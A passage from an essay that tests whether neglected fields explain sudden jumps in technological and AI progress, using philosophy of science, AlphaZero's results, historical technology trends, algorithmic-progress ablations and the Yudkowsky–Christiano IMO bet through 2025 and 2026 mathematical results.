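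Weather forecasting may not always depend on the usual estimate of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system, now running in real time, that predicts the weather directly from observations. If this system later overtakes the established ones, people will be able to check how far in advance its earlier results pointed to this and how much funding it had.

### When a repair is legitimate

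Popper proposed rules for repairs like this one in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He accepted that people can save any theory from any result by adding an assumption, changing a definition or doubting the experimenter. He therefore proposed to allow a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. He also permitted changes of definition, but said that they produce a modified theory, which people must test as if it were new.

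In the weather case, this means that anyone who redraws the field around machine-learning forecasting must redraw every other field in the same way. Translation, image recognition and chip-making then split into many small fields, one for each technique, and their long periods of gradual progress are no longer evidence about crowded fields. AI research splits too, with each promising new technique starting as a neglected field of its own. The neglect explanation can then still account for past jumps, but it no longer supports Christiano's forecast that AI as a whole will advance without them.

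Popper's rule can seem too strict, since scientists often keep a good theory through many failures. Imre Lakatos defended this practice in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He imagined a physicist who, like Le Verrier, proposes an unseen planet to explain another planet's unexpected orbit. When astronomers find nothing, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust hides it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. None of these failures logically forces him to give up Newton's theory.

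Lakatos concluded that one should judge a series of theories rather than a single theory. Each series has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they adjust. An adjustment is progressive if it predicts something new, and more so if some of the new predictions come true. If supporters only adjust the belt to fit results they already know, the series is degenerating. For the neglect explanation, the hard core would be the claim that gains follow effort, and the protective belt would include assumptions about where the field's boundary lies and how to measure input.

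By this standard, the repair for weather could be legitimate if it were more specific. A defender might propose that forecasting centres had plenty of physicists but few machine-learning engineers, and that this kind of shortage counts as neglect. This would yield the new and risky prediction that small machine-learning teams should also overtake physics-based models in other fields with large public data archives and few machine-learning engineers. Clare and colleagues report that the new AIFS cut errors in wave height by about 10% compared with the physics model. That result fits the prediction, but it is hardly independent evidence, because wind makes most waves and AIFS already predicted wind better. A success in a field that has little to do with weather would be stronger evidence.

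Paul Feyerabend, a critic of Lakatos, complained that the standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so nobody can say when its supporters should give up. Lakatos agreed that they may rationally continue, provided they don't deny its poor record. Even this mild condition would improve most arguments about neglect. A defender who redraws a boundary would have to count the old boundary's wrong answer as a failure.

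### Prediction and accommodation

These rules reflect an old dispute about whether a theory gains more support from a result it predicted than from one it accommodates, meaning one its supporters already knew when they framed the theory. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought successful predictions were especially strong evidence, while John Stuart Mill thought they mainly impressed the uninformed. Mill's side argues that the logical relation between a theory and a fact is the same whichever one somebody thought of first, so the order can't affect how much the fact supports the theory.

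The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example that makes Mill's position hard to accept. One person records 99 tosses of a coin, then predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. Both predict heads on the last toss. Almost everyone would trust the second person far more, because 99 correct predictions suggest that she has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

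Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained much of the difference between predicting data and accounting for them afterwards by overfitting, which is adjusting a theory so closely to known data that it also fits their chance features. Only someone who already has the data can overfit them. The date of a theory is therefore only a clue to how freely the theorist could adjust it to fit the result.

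We can estimate how much this freedom weakens the evidence for the neglect explanation. Suppose each of the five open choices has two defensible answers, giving 32 combinations. Suppose also that a jump is certain to fit if the explanation is true, and that each combination has a 10% chance of making it appear to fit if the explanation is false. A fit with a single combination chosen beforehand is then ten times as likely if the explanation is true, which is strong evidence. But a defender who can search all 32 combinations afterwards has about a 97% chance of finding at least one fit even if the explanation is false (1 − 0.9³²), so finding one is almost worthless as evidence. In practice the combinations overlap, so the chance would be lower than 97%, but the evidence would still be much weaker than a fit with a combination chosen beforehand.

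Past jumps can also test the explanation. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the drift in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier had tried to explain with a hidden planet. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years, but it still strongly supported the theory, because the theory had no number that Einstein could adjust to get the right answer. John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, argued more generally that a known fact supports a theory if nobody needed that fact to build the theory. AlphaGo could support the neglect explanation in the same way if the explanation's field boundary, trend and returns curve all came from sources other than AlphaGo.

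## Rival explanations and the comparisons that separate them

Even if the neglect explanation fitted AlphaGo without hindsight, something else might have caused the jump, because other explanations predict much the same record. Progress in Go may come in a few big discoveries, however many people look for them. A steady improvement may have passed a point at which it suddenly began to matter. Or Go may have had few researchers because there was little for them to do until somebody had the right idea.

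### Discoveries, thresholds and small fields

The writer Gwern Branwen argued for the big-discovery explanation in a comment that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reprints. By his account, Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had stopped improving before AlphaGo, and programs that used only that method still could not approach the human champions in 2021. He described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds another method in time. If this is right, ten more hobbyists in 2012 would probably not have made the programs any stronger. But Grace found that programs were still gaining about a stone a year when she finished her study in 2013, so any stall before AlphaGo must have been short.

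Branwen also argued for thresholds using the example of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Another commenter had pointed out that OpenAI's models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Branwen replied that new abilities had still appeared without warning, and that nobody could have told from the scores alone that one model would be useful when a slightly worse one was a toy.

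A threshold causes a jump in total value only if many users share it. If one company can use a translation program that makes five errors a page and another needs fewer than one, revenue will rise gradually as the program improves. The range needed to fly across the Atlantic, however, is the same for everyone. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships kept the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in a converted bomber. Once an aeroplane had enough range, the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed all at once. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress in how fast a military payload could cross. Aviation was hardly neglected by then, since governments had just paid for better aircraft during four years of war.

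The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was a jump of about 500 years on the same measure. A missile that coasts most of the way needs an initial speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was certain to be far faster than any aeroplane. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump. If a threshold caused a jump, some other measure of the same technology should have been rising steadily beforehand.

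Crowding may also be an effect of smooth progress rather than its cause. A commenter on the published exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky argued that a field with many small, profitable improvements attracts many people because ordinary researchers can make progress and money there, while a field with a few large improvements has room only for the few people who can find them. If so, a survey would find smooth progress in crowded fields and jumps in small ones even if adding people to a field never made its progress smoother.

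This might not matter to a forecaster. If AI is crowded because it offers many small improvements, those improvements should keep its progress smooth. But people may also crowd into AI because they hope for an enormous prize, as prospectors do in a gold rush, and in that case the crowding doesn't show that improvements are evenly spread.

Effort can also arrive after a jump and look like its cause. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 26 years. Laboratories around the world rushed to study similar ceramics, and within months one ceramic had reached 90 kelvin, a further jump of 140 years. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 a year. Yearly totals would show a quiet field, then an influx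 of researchers and two jumps at about the same time. Neglect explains the 1987 jump fairly well, because the researchers arrived before it, but it explains much less of the 1986 discovery that attracted them.

### What people notice and what they publish

Even a correct explanation of why performance jumps is hard to test when people mostly discuss the jumps. If researchers follow 100 benchmarks and each has a 10% chance of a surprising leap in a given year, they should expect ten leaps. Somebody who hears only about those ten will think that progress is very abrupt. Christiano made this point about EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games. He said that an event he would have given a 10% chance is little evidence against his view unless one also counts all the benchmarks where nobody beat the record by much.

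An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it was a jump. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more from AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method of image recognition, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. Penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths ten or more years ahead of trend either. Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, while two forgotten gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead. AI Impacts suspects that it may have got these figures only because it doesn't know of even earlier gins.

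Researchers' habits can also make progress look smoother than it is. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell smoothly for years, although he could list only about ten advances that mattered. One was batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a manageable range. Removing it from a current model would make it much worse, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. Later papers then gained the rest of the benefit a little at a time.

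When more people compete to set a record, they report more intermediate results. A crowded field's published results can therefore improve smoothly even if its discoveries are as uneven in size as those of a small field. This would still make jumps rarer in crowded fields, as Christiano expects, but only while researchers have a reason to publish each small gain. Greenblatt warned against assuming that smooth benchmarks imply smooth progress in future, when much more money may be at stake and incentives may be different.

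One reply to Greenblatt's post suggested that the age of a technology matters. The first aeroplanes to fly more than a few kilometres were abrupt improvements, whereas airliners now improve modestly from year to year. Young fields are usually also small, so age and neglect are easily confused. Telling them apart would require old fields that have stayed small, or young ones that were crowded from the start.

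### Why one jump cannot separate lumpiness from neglect

Another commenter on the exchange proposed describing a field by two numbers, one for the lumpiness of its discoveries and one for the total effort that people put into finding them. In a simple version of this model, E is the number of researchers and h is the number of researcher-years that a discovery takes on average. Discoveries then arrive every h ÷ E years. If they are all equally valuable, each brings as much progress as the field normally makes in that time, so

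years of progress from one discovery = h ÷ E

Suppose each discovery in some field is worth 20 years of progress. If one arrives five years after the last, AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 15 years. The field might have ten researchers and need 200 researcher-years for each discovery, or it might have 1,000 researchers and need 20,000. The record of progress would look the same either way. Adding 190 researchers would cut the value of a discovery to one year of progress in the small field, but only to about 17 years in the large one.

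We can estimate E by counting researchers and then infer h from the record, but an h inferred this way will fit any jump. A critic who calls Go lumpy and a defender who calls it neglected may be describing the same fraction, with the critic focusing on the numerator and the defender on the denominator. Testing either claim requires changing the effort while keeping the problem the same, or comparing several similar problems that have received different amounts of effort.

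Real discoveries also differ in value. A discovery 50 times as valuable as the average brings 50 × h ÷ E years of progress, so even a field that makes five discoveries a year could jump ten years ahead. Crowding makes such jumps rarer in this model, but how much rarer depends on the value of the largest discoveries, which is hard to estimate from ordinary years.

### AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go

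DeepMind ran something close to the right experiment, though for other reasons. In December 2017 it announced AlphaZero, which used a single method to learn chess, shogi and Go, starting with only the rules of each game. The three games therefore received similar new effort after unequal earlier effort. People had written chess programs since the 1950s, IBM had built a special computer to beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish had its network of volunteers. Shogi had a smaller community, mostly in Japan, with an annual championship that attracted dozens of programs. Go had the fourteen teams on Grace's list.

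The neglect explanation predicts the smallest gain in chess, a larger one in shogi and the largest in Go. Shogi's place in the middle is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured the effort behind it. These are the results that DeepMind reported, with the scores converted into Elo:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | about 50 |
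| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games | about 400 |
| Go | a version of AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games | about 80 |

Go seems not to fit the neglect explanation only because AlphaZero's opponent there was another DeepMind program, one much stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Measured against Crazy Stone, AlphaZero's lead in Go was well over 2,000 points, and the three games fall in the order the explanation predicts. If the baseline includes DeepMind's earlier work, that work also counts as past effort. In that case Go was no longer neglected by 2017, and the explanation correctly predicts that the largest gain would be in shogi.

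Three games can be ordered in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the predicted order a sixth of the time. The gap between chess and shogi also depends on how draws are counted. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together. AlphaZero won 155 of its 161 decisive games against Stockfish, which would be a lead of about 565 points, more than in shogi. Leaving out draws doesn't give a proper Elo rating, but it shows that the order of the two games could come from the rules of chess. There may also be a ceiling, since a better program has little room to win against one that already plays almost perfectly.

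The amount of training AlphaZero needed is a better measure in this respect, because draws affect it less. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Elmo at shogi after 110,000 training steps and Stockfish at chess after 300,000. Chess was again harder to improve on, as the neglect explanation predicts, although a training step may not be equivalent in the two games.

The possibility that the method suited Go best is harder to rule out. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting the pieces. Go programmers had no similar shortcut, so a network that learned to judge positions improved their programs much more. One missing discovery in Go could therefore explain the same order without any appeal to effort. Obscure chess variants could distinguish the two explanations. In many of them, counting pieces works well but only a few hobbyists have written programs, so the neglect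 explanation predicts a large gain from AlphaZero's method, while the missing-discovery explanation predicts a small one.

DeepMind also had different aims from earlier chess programmers. In his published discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that DeepMind wanted generality, not raw strength, and had tried to play chess with simpler code that did more things. A team that wanted only the strongest chess program might have gained more than 50 points.

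Chess also has a long performance record. When asked, Yudkowsky expected a graph of it to steepen a bit with IBM's Deep Blue, level off, and jump with DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years ahead of trend in the Swedish association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable departure, in 2008, was about four years ahead, and some of that came from the association's switch to faster computers. But the ratings cover programs that run on ordinary computers, so they leave out Deep Blue and AlphaZero.

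Stockfish's change to a neural network in 2020 is a useful addition because it brought a new idea into a crowded field on unchanged hardware. In the developers' tests, the change gained about 90 points. That is less than two years of progress at the earlier rate, since the best programs on the Swedish list had gained very roughly 50 points a year. Learning to judge positions had helped Go programs gain thousands of points, but it brought only a modest gain in chess. The prohibitive version predicts this, although draws and a ceiling would also have limited the gain.

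### Thirty-eight technology trends

A larger sample would help average out the peculiarities of particular games. AI Impacts' study of 38 trends provides one, but its researchers did not choose the trends to test neglect. They collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, searches and responses to a public bounty, then looked for measures with historical data. AI Impacts therefore treats its totals as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. On average, large and robust jumps supplied 14% of the progress in a trend, which is close to Christiano's guess of 10% for algorithms, but his guess also covered smaller jumps.

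Ten events were large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, in 1858
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 that fired shells 40 kilometres high
- the non-stop Atlantic flight of 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in 1931
- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the intercontinental missile, in 1957
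- the 90-kelvin superconductor, in 1987

Half of these involve fairly clear thresholds. A telegraph cable that reaches nine-tenths of the way across an ocean carries no messages, and a bomb with slightly too little uranium does not explode. Several others look more like decisions to spend money. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but building it required no new physics, only someone who wanted such a ship and would pay for it. Such cases fit the quantitative version of the neglect explanation if the cost rose as much as the size, but the study does not include spending data for each trend.

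It did sort the trends by what they measured. A feature is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes closer to the purpose, as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day does for a cotton gin. The counts below include every jump of at least ten years, robust or not:

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
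|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with an average of 0.7 across the other 22 trends. Christiano had given a reason to expect something like this when he argued, in discussing human evolution, that qualities people or natural selection directly optimize change gradually, while others can change very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump overnight. Nuclear weapons also fit this pattern. The energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years' worth of progress, but AI Impacts found no clear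 jump in destruction per dollar.

The contrast between 4.6 and 0.7 is weaker than it looks. Two trends in the size of British warships account for 17 of the 73 jumps, and four overlapping trends in the height of structures account for 20 to 32 more. So six closely related trends supplied at least half the total. The height records also go back thousands of years, which gives them far more time to jump. And height is an odd example of a neglected quality, since builders have competed directly for the title of tallest building. The height record jumps partly because it changes only when somebody finishes an enormous project.

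Above all, the type of measure is only a proxy for effort. Katja Grace, who led the study and wrote the earlier one on Go, listed as an unanswered question whether trends jump less when more effort goes more directly into improving them. That is almost exactly the neglect explanation's claim. She could not answer the question because she had the trends but not a measure of the effort behind each one.

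Christiano himself offered some evidence that neglect is not enough to produce jumps. A commenter had asked about new algorithms, which can greatly reduce the work in a calculation. Merge sort, for example, takes about 20 million steps to sort a million items, while a simple method that compares every item with every other takes about a trillion. Christiano replied that big jumps still seemed pretty rare, even for algorithmic problems that few people worked on and that had little funding. In areas such as graph algorithms and combinatorial optimization, he thought people usually found a fairly good method quickly and then improved it slowly. He added that his knowledge was not very deep.

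In sorting, for example, John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, the same year Konrad Zuse wrote down a slower method, so programmers never had a long, slow trend to jump from. If most small fields are like this, the permissive version needs a further condition, such as that a large improvement remains to be found. The commenter conceded that performance is usually more continuous than ideas, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and more ideas.

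### The old method with the new budget

In AI, unlike in shipbuilding, researchers can give an old method the funding its successor had and see how well it performs. In Go, by the estimate for Crazy Stone, matching AlphaGo Zero through more computing alone would have taken billions of times as much, which is not feasible in practice.

Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They thought this ratio might greatly understate the progress in image recognition, because earlier methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computing to do what newer methods were the first to do. They suggest that methods may often improve fastest before an ability first appears, when there is nothing yet to plot.

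Language models allow a closer comparison because the old method works fairly well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the sources of that gain. They mainly used ablation, removing a component from a system and measuring how much more computing the system then needs to perform equally well.

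In small models, better optimizers, normalization and similar refinements each usually cut the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement over the old method, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold improvement when they combined the changes in one model. Multiplying the gains from separate ablations can therefore overstate how much new ideas contribute.

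The gains grew when the researchers increased the computing budget. They trained both Transformers, the design behind modern language models, and LSTMs, the leading design before Transformers appeared in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the budgets of 2023 gave a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that improvement came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text.

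An LSTM with a 2023 computing budget would only match a modern model trained with 1/3,360 as much computing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the new methods were worth nearly six years of budget growth, and about six years had passed since the Transformer appeared. On these figures, larger budgets and new methods contributed about equally.

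That split holds only at 2023 budgets. At the smallest budgets in the study, the same ideas were worth less than a tenfold gain. Someone who imagines the new methods arriving before the money will credit most of the improvement to the money, while someone who imagines the reverse order will credit the methods. Neither person is wrong, because the methods and the money made each other more valuable. A neglect explanation that counts only computing fails here, since the old method could not have used the new budget nearly as well, and so does an explanation that mentions only the discovery.

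The results also help to explain how ideas of very uneven size can produce a smooth record of progress. The Transformer accounted for 72% of the logarithmic gain, but not all of that gain came in 2017, because its advantage grew with budgets. Performance could rise steadily for years as people spent more on an idea they already had. Most changes made since 2017 were small, which agrees with Christiano's remark in 2021 that new ideas were increasingly worth only a modest increase in model size. He attributed this to a maturing industry. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the smoothness came from steadily rising budgets and could end if budgets stopped rising or suddenly jumped.

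Ideas of this kind look unimpressive in cheap experiments, which is a reason for caution about Christiano's expectation that people in a big field notice a new technique well before it overtakes the old one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, so nobody would discover their value without spending a lot first.

The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation from tiny models. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, and small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the figure a lot. Even if the figure is right, we can use it only to separate the effect of ideas from that of computing, and not from that of research effort. Google's researchers found the Transformer while working on machine translation, which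 Christiano counts as a crowded field. More people might have found it sooner, or the same people might have missed it, and we can't learn which by rerunning the training.

Neglect also makes ablations harder to interpret. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how little effort the old method has received. Similarly, researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training procedure, was much worse for Transformers than its main alternative, until later work with better settings nearly closed the gap. Measuring how much of the LSTM's disadvantage comes from neglect would require tuning LSTMs as thoroughly as Transformers at every size, which Gundlach and colleagues consider infeasible for much larger models.

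## Predictions made in advance and how they turned out

The Go matches, the protein contests and the training runs were all over before anyone used them to test the neglect explanation. A forecast avoids that problem. Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to agree on a bet in September 2021, but in November they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and each problem is worth seven points. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, though four are sometimes enough.

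### From 4% to 8%

Christiano first said that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by a run of shocking theorem-proving results in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%. Someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky said his own estimate was at least 16%, and Christiano said his was below 4%.

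On those numbers, Yudkowsky thought success at least four times as likely as Christiano did. But Christiano had been relying on memories of the 2008 contest. When he looked at recent problems and medal thresholds, he found that four solutions had earned a gold more often than he remembered. He raised his probability of a gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem at any contest from 2022 to 2025, which he considered harder. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out these final terms and invited Yudkowsky to name a number above 16%, which would earn him more credit if he won. Yudkowsky didn't, so the final probabilities were 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano.

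### The excuse that Yudkowsky foresaw

In 2021, when theorem proving was a small field, Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano might use the neglect explanation if an AI won an early gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. There was no such result to explain yet, and the system they were discussing used a model with about 700 million parameters. Yudkowsky suggested Christiano could say that a model a hundred times larger would of course do better, because "there wasn't a lot of money there".

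Christiano replied that researchers might advance enormously by taking the easy improvements and spending hundreds or thousands of times as much, but he still didn't think this would be enough. His low odds therefore already allowed for a large increase in effort. If an AI won gold anyway, he would have to admit that he had misjudged the returns curve, because the effort had achieved more than he thought it could. He could not fairly blame the error on overlooking the money.

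He also wrote in February 2022 that the result would hardly bear on whether crowded fields progress smoothly, because investment in theorem proving had been low and the work had little economic importance. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. This meant that a gold wouldn't count against the prohibitive version of the neglect explanation, but he said so openly and more than three years in advance. He also couldn't count a failure to win gold as support for that version.

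He did say that the result could change another part of his view. He wrote that a gold would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit the speed of takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling does. He would then raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The neglect explanation is therefore uncomfortable for anyone who expects gradual change, because if progress often depends on somebody making a serious attempt, it can come suddenly wherever nobody has made one.

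### One point short in 2024

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. Even with another point, the result would not have counted for the bet. According to *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Christiano had said in advance that a silver or bronze would not surprise him, and had loosely put the chance at 20%.

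One of the four solutions, AlphaProof's answer to problem 6, could have caused an argument. Problem 6 is usually the hardest, and Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. But his 2021 definition counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. The 2024 problems fit that pattern, and the systems failed on problem 3, so by his definition they had not solved the hardest problem.

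Before the 2025 contest, Christiano published detailed judging rules on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the system before 15 July and could not change it after seeing the problems. The system had to produce one final proof per problem within the contestants' time limit, with no partial credit, so a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. The rules did not limit how much computing the system used, so a gold by itself would be weak evidence of how much effort had gone into it.

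### Gold in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit. Both scored 35 out of 42, the gold threshold. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions. According to a comment on Christiano's 2022 post, the market paid out for a gold and Christiano confirmed the result.

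Yudkowsky won on the gold medal, but neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved problem 6, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the outcome less than clear-cut because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem.

In the comment with his judging rules, Christiano had already said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He blamed his very low first numbers on a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks one knows well, and on Yudkowsky's having picked the question on which they differed most. Choosing questions this way is a general weakness of such bets. Two people who search dozens of topics for their largest disagreement will probably find one where somebody has made a mistake, and the result may then depend more on that mistake than on either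 person's theory.

### How far one result should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that one gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave:

16% ÷ 8% = 2

A reader who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. A reader who had given Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance should now give it 33%. Their first-week forecasts, 16% from Yudkowsky and 4% from Christiano, would make the ratio four to one and move those readers to 80% and 50%. But two to one is the fair ratio, because Christiano abandoned the 4% within a week, before anything in AI had changed.

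He described a ratio of 2 as one bit of credit, since each doubling counts as one bit. If no AI had won a gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in his favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. The bet was lopsided because both men thought a gold unlikely. The two men managed to arrange only one such bet, and it would take seven independent wins of this size to reach odds of a hundred to one (2⁷ = 128).

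A commenter argued that a fair observer should update by a factor of more like 1.05, not one bit (a factor of 2), because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and said it would be reasonable not to update very much. His own promised update on hard takeoff, from 30% to 50%, was slightly more than one bit, since it moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3.

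None of these ratios applies to the neglect explanation itself. To calculate one for it, somebody would have had to say in advance how likely a gold was if jumps come from new effort, and how likely if they don't. A believer in the permissive version might have given a gold more than 16%, because the field was small and money was arriving. So the result counts against Christiano's estimate of what extra effort would achieve, but slightly strengthens the broader claim that neglected fields can leap ahead.

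The contest problems also weaken the evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, but not the sixth, rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 on the American national olympiad. In a normal year, with two hard problems, the same models might have missed gold. DeepMind would have reached gold a year earlier, in 2024, if the threshold had been slightly lower and it had met the time limit. Christiano's 8% was meant to cover this kind of luck over four contests, but luck is weak evidence about how progress responds to effort.

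### Explanations after the medal

Soon after the result, a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) wrote that the gold "was obviously going to happen", although the prediction market had stood at only about 45% shortly before. He added that for anything current techniques can reach, the timing depends mainly on "prioritization and developer skill". This amounts to a neglect explanation, and it would have fitted a gold in 2024 or 2027 just as well.

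*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* relied instead on a trend in how long people need for the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. Starting from 20 minutes, three doublings give 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that IMO contestants have per problem. A critic replied that "was predictable" suggested wiggling after the fact, and that if there had been a real prediction, the author could have written "was predicted".

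Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of a gold medal. Nearly all of that probability came from the chance that the contest would have few hard combinatorics problems, and he said that a gold in such a year would tell us little. The contest did have few hard combinatorics problems, but general language models won the medals instead of AlphaProof. Burnham admitted that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

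Whether a lack of funding explains OpenAI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depends on which field the system belongs to. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the IMO. One of them, Noam Brown, credited a small team with an idea that few people believed in, but also years of research and engineering by many others. The result came from a handful of people if the field is Olympiad mathematics, but from the best-funded field in AI if it is general language models. In the second case, a shortage of money for theorem proving does not explain much of the result.

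A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs, so three companies tied using at least two different methods. Ties would be expected in a field that had become crowded, but five fairly easy problems and one extremely hard one would also have produced them.

### The famous problems of 2026

The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote after the 2025 contest that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced such a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months before the announcement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem solved by a language model. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium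 problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released about 700 results at once. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and confirmed every step.

Two quite different kinds of neglect might explain these results. Mathematicians may have neglected the problems, or AI developers may have neglected mathematics.

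Neglect by mathematicians plausibly explains some of the smaller successes. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of which few people ever tried to answer. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list, did not know about. Those ten had attracted so little interest that they were still listed as open after somebody had solved them.

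Neglect does not explain the famous jumps in AI performance. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's model proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, which had been an open question for roughly 90 years. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. They were still trying when Alpöge made his announcement, and hours later another mathematician made public a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Experts are still checking it.

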